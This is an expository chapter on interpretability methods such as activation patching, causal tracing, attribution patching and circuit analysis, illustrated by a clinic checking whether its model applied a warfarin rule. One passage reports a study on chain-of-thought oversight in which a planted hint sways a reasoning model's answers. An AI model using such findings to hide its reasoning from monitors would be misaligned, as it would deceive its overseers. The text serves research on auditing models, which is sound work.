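The patch described above restores a clean activation in the changed run. The investigator can also put an activation from the changed run into the clean run, which removes whatever the warfarin entry contributed there. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call the first kind of patch denoising and the second noising, and note that researchers use both.

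Restoring an activation in the changed run tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the advice, given everything else in that run, while removing it from the clean run tests whether it was necessary there. The two tests can give different results, as the table shows for an attention head that may or may not share a function with another head.

| How the entry reaches the advice | Restore this head in the changed run | Remove this head's information from the clean run |
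|---|---|---|
| Through this head alone | Advice returns | Advice changes |
| Through either of two heads | Advice returns | No change |
| Only through both heads together | No change | Advice changes |

Removing heads one at a time will miss a pair in which either head is enough. Restoring them one at a time can find such a pair, but will miss one whose heads have to act together. In a dispute over a single run, removal has the advantage of starting from a replay of that run. If removing single heads has no effect, the investigator should try removing several at once before concluding that the entry didn't matter.

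### Causal tracing and the location of facts

Vig and colleagues (2020) adapted this kind of intervention for language models from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

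"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) ran GPT-2 XL three times on a sentence about the Space Needle. The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle", so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". The third kept the noise but restored one vector to its value from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

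Meng and colleagues expected strong effects just before the answer, but they did not expect one earlier, at the subject's last token. When they restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention heads separately at that token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They tested this by changing the weights of one such block so that the model would give a different answer, the same kind of edit used in the Eiffel Tower experiment in the first section.

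### How the choice of change and measure affects the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the result depended on the use of noise. They repeated the factual experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, both with noise and with the subject replaced by a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with replacement. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They do not conclude that the peak was false, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper result.

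A second task suggested why the methods disagree. GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and certain heads in the model copy the name they attend to. These heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that normally guides the copying heads recovered the full logit difference when the prompt was corrupted by replacing a name, but only about half of it when the prompt was corrupted with noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the heads as well as hiding the name. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement wherever possible, as in the clinic's switch from warfarin to a vitamin.

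The results also depend on which word is replaced. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three main name-copying heads, but changing the other two names revealed all three with almost every method. In the clinic example, "warfarin" appears in both the record and the rule. Replacing it in one place traces the effect of that occurrence, so an investigator who wants to know whether the model applied the rule to the record should test both replacements.

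The choice of measure can also change the result. In the warfarin example, the patch restores 0.7 of the gap in logit difference but 0.84 of the gap in probability, if "avoid" and "take" are the only possible answers. Probability is particularly poor at revealing components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda knew of two such heads for the name task. They found both with logit difference but only one with probability, because the right name already had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and restoring a harmful head could hardly lower it.

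Many researchers also restore several neighbouring layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda did this for factual recall, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may work together, or the larger patch may block corrupted information that a single-layer patch lets through. Either way, the investigator can attribute the effect only to the whole group of layers, not to the middle one.

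### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

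They then redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. In this version, tracing results did predict editing success to some extent, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer to edit still worked better.

Tracing can still be right about where information passes during a run, despite this finding. But researchers often confirm a location by editing it and observing the expected change, which is weak evidence if edits elsewhere would have worked too. In GPT-J, edits achieved an average success score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The clinic's investigator might therefore reverse the advice by altering layer 20 even if the original computation didn't depend on that layer. The investigator also needs to know what happens when other layers are altered, and whether layer 20 held the relevant information in the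 original run.

### A quantity the model encodes but does not send on

The clearest demonstration that a condition can be encoded without being used comes from a small arithmetic task. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to pick one digit out of a number. The input gives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, counted from zero on the right. In base 10, the digit of 437 at position 1 is 3. The general formula is

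*answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod *B*" means taking the remainder after division by *B*. For 437, this gives 437 / 10 = 43.7, then 43, then 3. A model could work in these stages, so there are definite intermediate values to look for.

They trained three ten-layer networks from scratch, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% exact answers on combinations of numbers and bases kept out of training. Linear probes recovered all the intermediate values. The table compares the best probe's *R²*, the fraction of the variation it explains, with that of a linear model given only *N*, *B* and *D*.

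| Value | Best probe | Linear model on *N*, *B* and *D* | Where the probe did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bᴰ* | 1.00 | 0.25 | At the digit *D*, layer 0 |
| *N / Bᴰ*, before and after rounding | 0.96 | 0.50 | At the digit *D*, layer 2 |
| The answer | 0.94 | 0.33 | At an output position, layer 9 |

The values appear in roughly the order the staged method would produce, but probes on untrained networks with the same architecture also recovered much of the intermediate information, in some cases nearly as well. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score for *Bᴰ*, but at most 32.8% for the quotients.

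Darade and Thorat next tested at which layers the output positions depend on information from the position of *D*, where the probes had found the quotients. They blocked attention from the output positions to that position, adding one layer at a time from layer 0, and left all other attention in place. Blocking layer 0 had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73.08%, and blocking every layer reduced it to 32.06%. When they started from the last layer instead, accuracy was still 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked and 91.04% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, but it fell to 35.06% when they also blocked layer 1. The outputs therefore depend mainly on information they receive in very early layers, although the probes could read the quotients best a little later.

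Blocking attention shows that the route matters, but it doesn't show what information the route carries. To find out, the researchers used patching. They ran the network on a second input, the donor, and took its keys and values at the position of *D*, which are the vectors that attention reads from that position. They then ran the original input with the output positions reading the donor's keys and values for *D*, and left everything else unchanged. When they did this at layer 1 alone, with donors that differed in *D*, the network gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and kept the original answer in 25.11%.

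The decisive test used all layers and three kinds of donor. For 437 in base 10 at position 1, the answer is 3. If the route carries the quotient, a donor with 457 should push the answer towards 5. If it carries only the digit position, that donor should have no effect, but a donor with position 2 should change the answer to 4.

| The donor differs only in | Network gives the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
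|---|---|---|
| The number *N* | 100% | 0% |
| The base *B* | 100% | 0% |
| The position *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The outputs therefore receive *D* along this route but no usable information about the quotient, even though a probe can read the quotient almost perfectly at its source.

The staged calculation could still take place elsewhere before the output. Darade and Thorat therefore searched backwards from the output positions and kept only the attention connections whose removal reduced accuracy. The networks still reached 93.40% accuracy with 28.33% of the possible connections between positions. In these reduced networks, *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output positions mostly separately and combine there. The three networks shared 17 of 18 connections. The connections kept by the search are enough for most of the performance, but other sets might be enough too.

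The experiment rules out only that the tested routes carry the quotients as the main intermediate values. It doesn't establish how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the network may still carry out some form of the calculation there. The networks are also tiny, with inputs of at most 13 tokens, so the experiment can't show how often large language models encode values without using them. It does show that a probe can score near-perfectly at a position even when the route from that position doesn't use the value.

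The clinic's investigator could choose donors in the same way. If the model carries forward the fact that the patient takes warfarin, rather than the word itself, an activation from another patient's record that lists Coumadin should restore the advice, but one from a record that mentions only the mother's warfarin should not. Researchers call this an interchange intervention when the donor comes from a different input and the investigator predicts the result from a proposed algorithm. A later section uses interchange interventions to test whole algorithms.

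### Patching a rule that says "do not"

The warfarin rule is a negative instruction that names the thing the model should avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied such instructions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that call for a single word, for example the capital of France with an instruction not to use "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when that word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

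To see where the instruction took effect, Rana ran 250 of the prompts with and without it. He then took the residual stream at the position where the answer begins in the run without the instruction, and substituted it at the same position in the run with the instruction. Up to layer 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. The early layers may still process the instruction, since information about it can reach later layers from other positions. In runs where the model had followed the instruction, the patch raised the probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

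Layer 27 is the model's last, so the patch there reproduces the output the model gives without the instruction, and the 0.38 is how much the instruction had lowered the probability. The small effects up to layer 25 are more informative, because the last two layers could apparently reapply most of the suppression after the patch, presumably by reading the instruction again from other positions.

In runs where the model had produced the forbidden word, the same patches lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so on average the instruction had made the word more likely. But Rana had chosen equal numbers of failures from five levels of initial probability, although most failures occur at the highest level. Across all 624 failures, the instruction raised the word's probability in only 27%.

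The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. Examining attention weights only in the failures would have misled an investigator. The clinic should therefore also apply any test of failure to runs in which the model followed the rule.

The study also shows how easily patching code goes wrong. In the first version, each patch reused stored results that earlier patches had modified. Rana reran everything and added a check that patching nothing leaves the output exactly the same. Any investigator can add this check with little effort.

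### A hint with no single location

Patching can also fail to find anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the hint and chose the professor's answer with it, so the hint affected these decisions.

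Li and colleagues tried to locate its influence by patching activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They used the same restoration formula and compared these cases with controls in which the hint had not changed the answer. A site that carried the hint's influence should restore more in the changed cases. They ran seven tests:

- patching with controls matched by question and subject
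- a test of whether the position of the hinted answer explained the effect
- the same test after the model's reasoning
- a test with candidate layers chosen on other cases
- a scan of six layers and the last 24 token positions
- patching the sites that the scan selected
- a test of selected sites on cases held out from the selection

Only the scan gave a positive difference. It selected the best of 144 combinations of layer and position, so a few could look good by chance, as with the useless probes in the previous section. Patching the selected sites gave a negative difference, and so did the test on held-out cases.

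They consider two explanations possible. The hint's influence may be spread over many places and vary with the context, or their methods may be too limited to find a compact mechanism that exists. The results don't show which is right, partly because of how they calculated *R*. They limited it to values between 0 and 1, and its denominator varied in size and even sign from case to case. As an illustration, suppose *m* is 3.0 without the hint and 2.8 with it in a control. A patch that shifts *m* by 0.2 would get the full score of 1, while a patch that moves *m* from −2.0 to 1.5 in a changed case would get only 0.7, despite causing a much larger shift. A negative difference is therefore poor evidence that the patches had less effect in the changed cases.

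For the clinic, a failed search for one decisive activation would not outweigh an input edit that showed the warfarin entry mattered.

### Backup components

A component can matter in the original run and still appear unimportant when an investigator removes it, because later components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it in experiments on factual recall and relates it to "backup heads" that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text. It found partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers, and the pattern also held across model sizes and families.

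The investigator can detect the fault by comparing a head's direct contribution to the output with the effect of removing it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the difference between "avoid" and "take", but removing it lowers *m* by only 0.5 (illustrative figures). Later components must have made up the other 1.5. The investigator can then remove the head again while holding those components at their values from the clean run. In the disputed run, the head was intact and later components did not have to compensate for its loss, so the drop of 0.5 understates its part in the advice. Ranking components by the effect of removing them has the same weakness, as *The Hydra Effect* points out.

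### Patches that activate a dormant path

Patching a whole activation replaces everything in it, including information about things other than warfarin. For a more precise test, the investigator can replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction *v*, a vector of length 1:

*a_patched = a_changed + [v · (a_clean − a_changed)] v*

Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this can produce a convincing but false result. In a simplified example, the activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the record lists warfarin and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses this number. The second is 0 for every ordinary record, but a positive value would make the model advise against ibuprofen. The activation is then (1, 0) for the clean record and (−1, 0) for the changed one.

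Now let *v* be (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the directions of the two numbers. The formula gives a patched activation of (0, 1). The second number is now positive, which it was not in either run, so the advice changes. In ordinary runs, no information passes from the first number to the second. The direction still appears to carry the warfarin entry, because the first number varies with the entry and the second affects the advice.

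In this example, patching the whole activation reveals the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the advice as it was in the changed run. When patching part of an activation has a larger effect than patching all of it, there is reason to suspect that the partial patch has activated a path the model doesn't normally use. This risk is greatest when software searches for the direction with the highest restoration, since the search gives a high score to any direction that changes the answer.

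Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad and can include explanations that are intuitive and desirable. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, though they agree that the examples have advanced the field. The comparison with the whole activation matters more to an investigator than this disagreement, and it takes only one more run.

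### Activations the model never produces

A related problem arises when an intervention puts the model into a state it would not reach by itself. Setting an activation to zero can do this, as can the noise in causal tracing. The model's answer may then change because the intervention damaged the computation, even if the activation had nothing to do with warfarin. Patching from a real run reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the patched run combines a vector from one record with vectors from another.

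Random interventions of the same kind show how much change comes from the disturbance alone. In a separate experiment on computer code, Li and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a model's reasoning identified a security vulnerability. They then replaced the part of the activations along the probe's direction with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same along random directions changed 5 to 11 verdicts. Only 36 of the 59 pairs had verdicts that could be compared, and the difference from the random directions was borderline (*p* = 0.051).

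The clinic's investigator can run similar controls. Patching in an activation from a record with a different vitamin should not change the advice, nor should patching at positions unrelated to the medication list. It also helps to check the model's other behaviour, because if a patched model gives incoherent answers about knee pain, the investigator can learn little from its advice about ibuprofen.

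### A faster approximation and its errors

Each patch needs its own pass through the model. Kramár and colleagues calculated that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, far too many to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. The gradient *g* gives the rate at which *m* changes with each number in an activation. The estimated effect of a patch is

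*g · (a_clean − a_changed)*.

Attribution patching treats the effect as a straight line. Suppose, again for illustration, that moving an activation a fraction *t* of the way to its clean value gives *m = −2 + t + 2.5t²*. The true effect at *t* = 1 is 3.5, which gives the *R* of 0.7 from the original example. But the slope at *t* = 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 1 and an *R* of 0.2.

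Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons the estimate can miss important components. An attention weight may be so close to 0 or 1 that small changes hardly affect it, although the full patch would. Or a component may affect the answer in two opposing ways that nearly cancel, so that a slight error in one makes the estimated total far too small. They recalculate attention weights exactly to fix the first problem, and block gradients through one layer at a time to reduce the second. They recommend then running the full patch on the highest-ranked components. This removes components that only seemed important, but cannot recover any that the estimate ranked too low to be patched.

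Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the network's response to the patch. Their correction adds the next term of the approximation:

*effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ*,

where *δ = a_clean − a_changed* and *H* describes how the gradient itself changes. In the example above, the extra term is 2.5, so the estimate becomes exactly 3.5. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives what they call a reliability score, although a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. The score here is 2.5, and they flag anything above 0.3.

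For large patches, one correction may overshoot, so they also divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Single correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
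| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The correction works very well for names in two of the models but barely helps with facts, and in Pythia-410M a single correction more than doubled the error. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged the problem, and the correction moved it up to 12th. A flag doesn't reliably indicate a large error, however. In Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

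Zhang and Wang tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, mainly by changing a single token. A patient's record may need larger changes, for example when the drug appears in both the medication list and a doctor's letter. The clinic can use the approximation to decide where to look, but it should base any claim about the disputed run on actual patches.

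## Following the path from condition to decision: circuit analysis

Activation patching might show that the advice depends on one activation at the warfarin entry and another at the last position, but not how the two are connected. The clinic's claim that its model applied the rule is a claim about that connection. To find the connection, researchers test both the components and the links between them. They look for a circuit, a subset of components and links that they claim carries out the behaviour. In a circuit for the warfarin rule, a "list head" might find the entry in the medication list, an MLP block might register that the rule applies, and an "advice head" might bring that result to the position where the advice begins.

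### Patching a single connection

Apart from a rescaling step, what a component reads from the residual stream at one position is a sum,

*x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ*,

where *e* is the token's initial vector and each *o* is the output of an earlier component at that position. Path patching replaces one term of this sum, and only for one receiver. If *o₁* comes from the list head, the receiver gets

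*x′ = x − o₁ + ô₁*,

where *ô₁* is the list head's output in another run. All other components still receive *o₁*.

Suppose the investigator starts from the changed run, in which the record lists a vitamin. Restoring the list head's clean output for every component gives an *R* of 0.7, and restoring it only for the advice head gives 0.6 (illustrative figures). In this example, most of the list head's effect passes through the advice head.

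Attention heads allow a more specific test, because they use their input in three ways. A head computes a query *q* from the vector at the current position, and a key *k* and a value *v* from the vector at each position it can attend to. The attention weight for a position grows exponentially with *q·k*. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head attends to, and the values are the information it copies from them. An investigator who patches only the query can test whether the rule affected the head's attention through the query.

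Path patching tests only the pairs of components that someone chooses, and 1,000 heads form up to about 500,000 pairs. It also doesn't show what information a connection carries. In the base-digit experiment, the route to the output carried the digit position but not the quotient, even though a probe could read the quotient where the route began.

### Pruning connections automatically

Software can search many more connections by approximating their effects. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, used edge attribution patching to study how four small models judge whether a worked sum is valid. This method applies the gradient approximation from the previous section to connections. They kept the highest-scoring connections and looked for the smallest set, or circuit, with faithfulness between 99% and 101%. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's result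 the circuit reproduces by itself.

For each wording of the problem, 100 to 900 connections (less than 0.1% of the total) were enough, but the set varied with the wording. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 245 connections that appeared for at least five of the eight wordings had an average faithfulness of about 100% for one type of error. For another type, the 53 connections that appeared for all eight wordings did almost as well. An investigator who finds a circuit with one style of patient record should therefore test it again on records written like the disputed one.

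Another method gives each component a switch, then trains the switches to turn off as many components as possible while preserving the answer. Either method can discard a backup component. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that edge attribution patching does not guarantee a complete circuit. As with patching, the result also depends on what replaces the deleted activations. Even if the circuit is complete, someone still has to work out what each part does.

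### Attribution graphs

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace a single run through features that people can read. The method has five main steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks. It turns their inputs into a few active features from a large set, and predicts their outputs from those features.
2. Run the original model on the input and fix the attention weights at their values from that run.
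3. Add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs from that of the real MLP blocks. For this input, the corrected replacement then gives exactly the same answer as the model.
4. Calculate each feature's contribution to later features and to the answer. With the attention weights fixed, this is simply *a × w*, where *a* is the feature's activation and *w* is the strength of the connection.
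5. Remove weak contributions, group similar features, and label them by looking at texts that activate them.

Researchers can then change a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a feature labelled "bleeding risk" receives 1.5 from a warfarin feature, 0.4 from an old-age feature and 0.6 from error terms (illustrative figures). The warfarin feature supplies 60% of the input, and 24% is unexplained. The error terms make the contributions add up to the total, but they may hide a part of the computation that matters to the dispute.

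Fixing the attention weights leaves out more, because the graph can then show that a head copied information from the warfarin entry but not why it attended to that entry. This omission is serious for the clinic, since a head can carry out a check through where it attends. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note the gap in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and add that a later method, which traces contributions through queries and keys, made progress but usually does not produce simple attention circuits.

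### Filter heads

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of such a check. Sharma and colleagues gave Llama-70B a list of objects followed by a question, such as which one is a fruit. At the last token, some heads in the middle layers, which they call filter heads, attended mainly to the item that met the condition.

To test what these heads do, the researchers took the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. When they patched 79 heads together, the model chose the fruit from the new list in 86.3% of cases. Copying the earlier answer can't explain this, since the lists had no items in common. The transfer also worked in 80% of cases when the original list contained no fruit. When they added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together,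 the model selected items that met either condition in 65% of cases.

To test the keys, Sharma and colleagues inserted the fruit query and then swapped the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of 552 cases. The query therefore contains the condition and the key contains the item's relevant properties, so the head compares them when it computes *q·k*.

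The same heads also handled some other conditions. Transferring their queries worked in 83.6% of cases when the condition was about a person's profession, but in only 50.4% for nationality and 4.1% for rhyming words. A mechanism that recognises "a drug that affects bleeding" might therefore fail on a condition about spelling.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads. They blocked the heads from moving information to the last token and compared the effect with blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads. They used only prompts the model normally answers correctly.

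| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select it from lettered options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

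The last task is the closest to the warfarin rule, which requires checking only whether the record lists the drug. The filter heads were hardly necessary for this task, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model may perform it another way. If the clinic's investigator found filter heads that attend to warfarin, they would still have to show that the advice depends on those heads.

### A check made while reading

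The filter heads' role also depends on the order of the prompt. When the question came before the list, transferring their queries almost never worked. Sharma and colleagues proposed that in this case the model compares each item with the condition as it reads the list and stores the result with that item as a flag, so that at the end it only has to find the flagged item.

They tested this by planting a flag on the wrong item. Suppose the list contains an apple, a bus, a violin and a hammer, and the prompt asks for the vehicle. The experiment has two parts:

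1. At one layer, replace the activations at the last two tokens with those from a prompt that asks for the fruit.
2. At every layer, replace the violin's activations with those from a prompt that asks for a musical instrument. Replace the other items' activations with ones from prompts whose questions they don't match.

The model should choose the apple or the bus if it compares the items with a condition at the end, and the violin if it relies on flags, even though a violin is neither a fruit nor a vehicle. When the replacement at the last two tokens was in an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the item in the violin's place. In later layers, that replacement copies the decision from the other prompt. When the question came after the list, the planted item had little influence, as expected, because an item's activations can't depend on a question the model hasn't read yet.

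The two strategies can operate together. Queries from prompts with the question first still transferred to prompts with the question last in 39.8% of cases, so the filter heads encoded some of the condition even when the question came first.

The clinic's rule is in the system prompt, so the model processes it before the patient's record. It could compare warfarin with the rule at the medication list and store the result there, perhaps thousands of tokens before it gives any advice. The heads at the last position would then only have to retrieve that result. An investigator who looked for the comparison at the last position would miss it and might wrongly conclude that the model had never checked. If the rule came after the record, the model could make the comparison only once it had processed the rule.

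To tell these strategies apart, the investigator could run the model on the same record with a rule that names lithium instead of warfarin. In that run, the activations at the warfarin entry should still encode the drug, but no match with the rule. The investigator can insert either these activations or the queries from the last position into a replay of the disputed run. The table shows the expected results.

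| Where the model compares the drug with the rule | Insert the activations at the entry | Insert the queries at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| At the entry | Advice changes | Little or no change |
| At the last position | Little or no change | Advice changes |
| At both, if either is enough | Little or no change | Little or no change |

If neither replacement alone has an effect, the investigator should make both together before ruling out a check. The model may also store the result at a token near the entry, such as the end of the line, so the replacement should cover those tokens too.

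### Finding the rule and the fact

To apply the warfarin rule, the model must also find the rule and combine it with a fact. In *A Implies B* (2024), researchers at Purdue University and Google studied this with small logic problems. In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the model must find the value of C. A short proof starts with "A is true", or with "D is true" if the model must find the value of E instead. The researchers patched heads between the two versions to see which affected the first letter of the proof.

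In Gemma-2-9B, they found four groups of heads, and gave attention figures for a typical head in each:

- Rule-locating heads find the rule that the question is about. At the question's letter, one of them gave over 85% of its attention to the conclusion of that rule.
- Mover heads carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
- Fact-processing heads look for the relevant fact, to which one of them gave about 60% of its attention.
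- Decision heads attend to the letter that should start the proof, which received about 80% of one head's attention.

They then kept 13 heads from these groups as normal and replaced the activations of all the others with those from the version with the other question. This circuit preserved 94% of the normal difference between the scores of the two possible letters. With no heads kept, the figure was −100%, meaning the model favoured the other letter just as strongly. Removing only the fact-processing heads from the circuit reduced the figure from 94% to 17%, and removing any other group made it negative. This sequence from the rule through the fact to the decision is close to what the clinic would need to demonstrate.

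In all three models studied, the circuit was active mainly after the question. The models mostly did not work out that C is true before then, although they could have done so as soon as they had read the rules and facts. This result does not conflict with the flags that Sharma and colleagues found, because the question came first in their problems and last in these. By contrast, small three-layer transformers trained only on these problems had already encoded part of the answer in their second layer, so an investigator can't assume that a check takes place at the same point in every model.

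These circuits cover only the first letter of the proof, and most of the evidence about what the heads do comes from attention patterns. Mistral-7B solved about 70% of the problems with "or" and Gemma-2-9B about 83%, and both did worse with "and". Gemma-2-27B handled both with 86% accuracy, but some of its fact-processing heads affected the answer directly, without passing through the decision heads, so a circuit found in Gemma-2-9B would be an unreliable guide to Gemma-2-27B.

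### Checking an attempted answer

A reasoning model may also check what it has just written. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries several calculations, writing "not 28" after a wrong attempt and "this works" after 40 × 14 / 20.

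Linear probes could usually tell right attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy. To find out how the model tells them apart, Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct solution, and found 33 out of 576. On 300 problems that the model had solved and confirmed, turning off all 33 heads, or just three of them in layer 17, almost always stopped it from recognising its correct solution. The model then labelled correct attempts as wrong and kept trying.

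The three heads normally activate parts of later MLP blocks that promote words such as "success". With those MLP parts turned off, the model was less certain but still confirmed the answer. These results are good evidence that the heads are necessary for the check in this model. The heads might make the comparison themselves or only fetch the target number for a later component to use. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different small sets that also disabled the check when turned off, so Lee and colleagues claim only to have found a critical component, not a full circuit.

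The mechanism was less compact in a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Lee and colleagues had to turn off 351 of its 1,920 heads, and the model usually rejected the right solution at first but then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. An investigator who examined only the first rejection would have missed this later check. The task was easy to study because the prompt contained the target number. A check that relies on general knowledge, such as whether Coumadin is warfarin, might work differently.

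### Models that know the answer but check something else

Bertolazzi and colleagues found circuits that check solutions using the wrong evidence. Each problem contains a sum and a conclusion, for example "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Some versions have an error in either the sum or the conclusion, and the model has to say whether the solution is valid. The four models' average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%.

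The circuits contain what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend strongly from the conclusion to the sum when the digits match, whether or not the sum is right. The models should therefore miss an error that appears in both the sum and the conclusion, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models had great difficulty with these cases, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B was right only 12.4% of the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues then copied the activations of six consistency heads from a problem with a detectable error into one with matching errors. This was enough to control whether the model reported an error. They also patched six other heads as a comparison.

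Yet every model could calculate all the sums correctly. Linear probes found the right result only in the higher layers, but the circuit compared the digits in the middle layers, so the models seem to compute the answer too late for the check to use it. To test this, Bertolazzi and colleagues added an activation from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the result was available, to the layer 1 vector at the next digit. They report that accuracy on matching errors improved by about 81%, presumably percentage points.

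The same could happen in the clinic. Suppose that in layer 30 its model compares the medication list with the rule, but it identifies Coumadin as warfarin only in layer 50. A probe in a late layer would detect that the patient takes warfarin, and the model could output this fact if prompted, but the comparison would have run without it. To detect such a fault, the investigator has to compare the layer where a probe first finds the condition with the layers where patching affects the advice.

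This evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters adding single-digit numbers, so it doesn't show that larger models have the same gap.

### A refusal that familiarity switches off

A condition can also affect a decision by removing a default. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names unless something inhibits the circuit. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress the refusal, and Claude then answers.

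Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question or decline, and tested the result by changing the features involved. When they activated the features for a known answer in a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model stopped declining and made up a sport for him. The features therefore affect the decision, but they respond to whether a name is familiar, not to whether the model can supply the requested fact. This may explain some of Claude's invented answers. For example, Andrej Karpathy's name may activate these features and suppress the refusal, so that the model names a paper he did not write.

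The clinic's model could work similarly. It might advise against painkillers by default, unless features for "no dangerous interaction" suppress that advice. Warfarin would then affect the decision by keeping those features inactive. An attribution graph of the disputed run would show no contribution from them, because an inactive feature has *a* = 0 and therefore *a × w* = 0. The investigator would need a second graph, for the record with a vitamin, to see what warfarin had prevented.

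### Testing a prescribed algorithm

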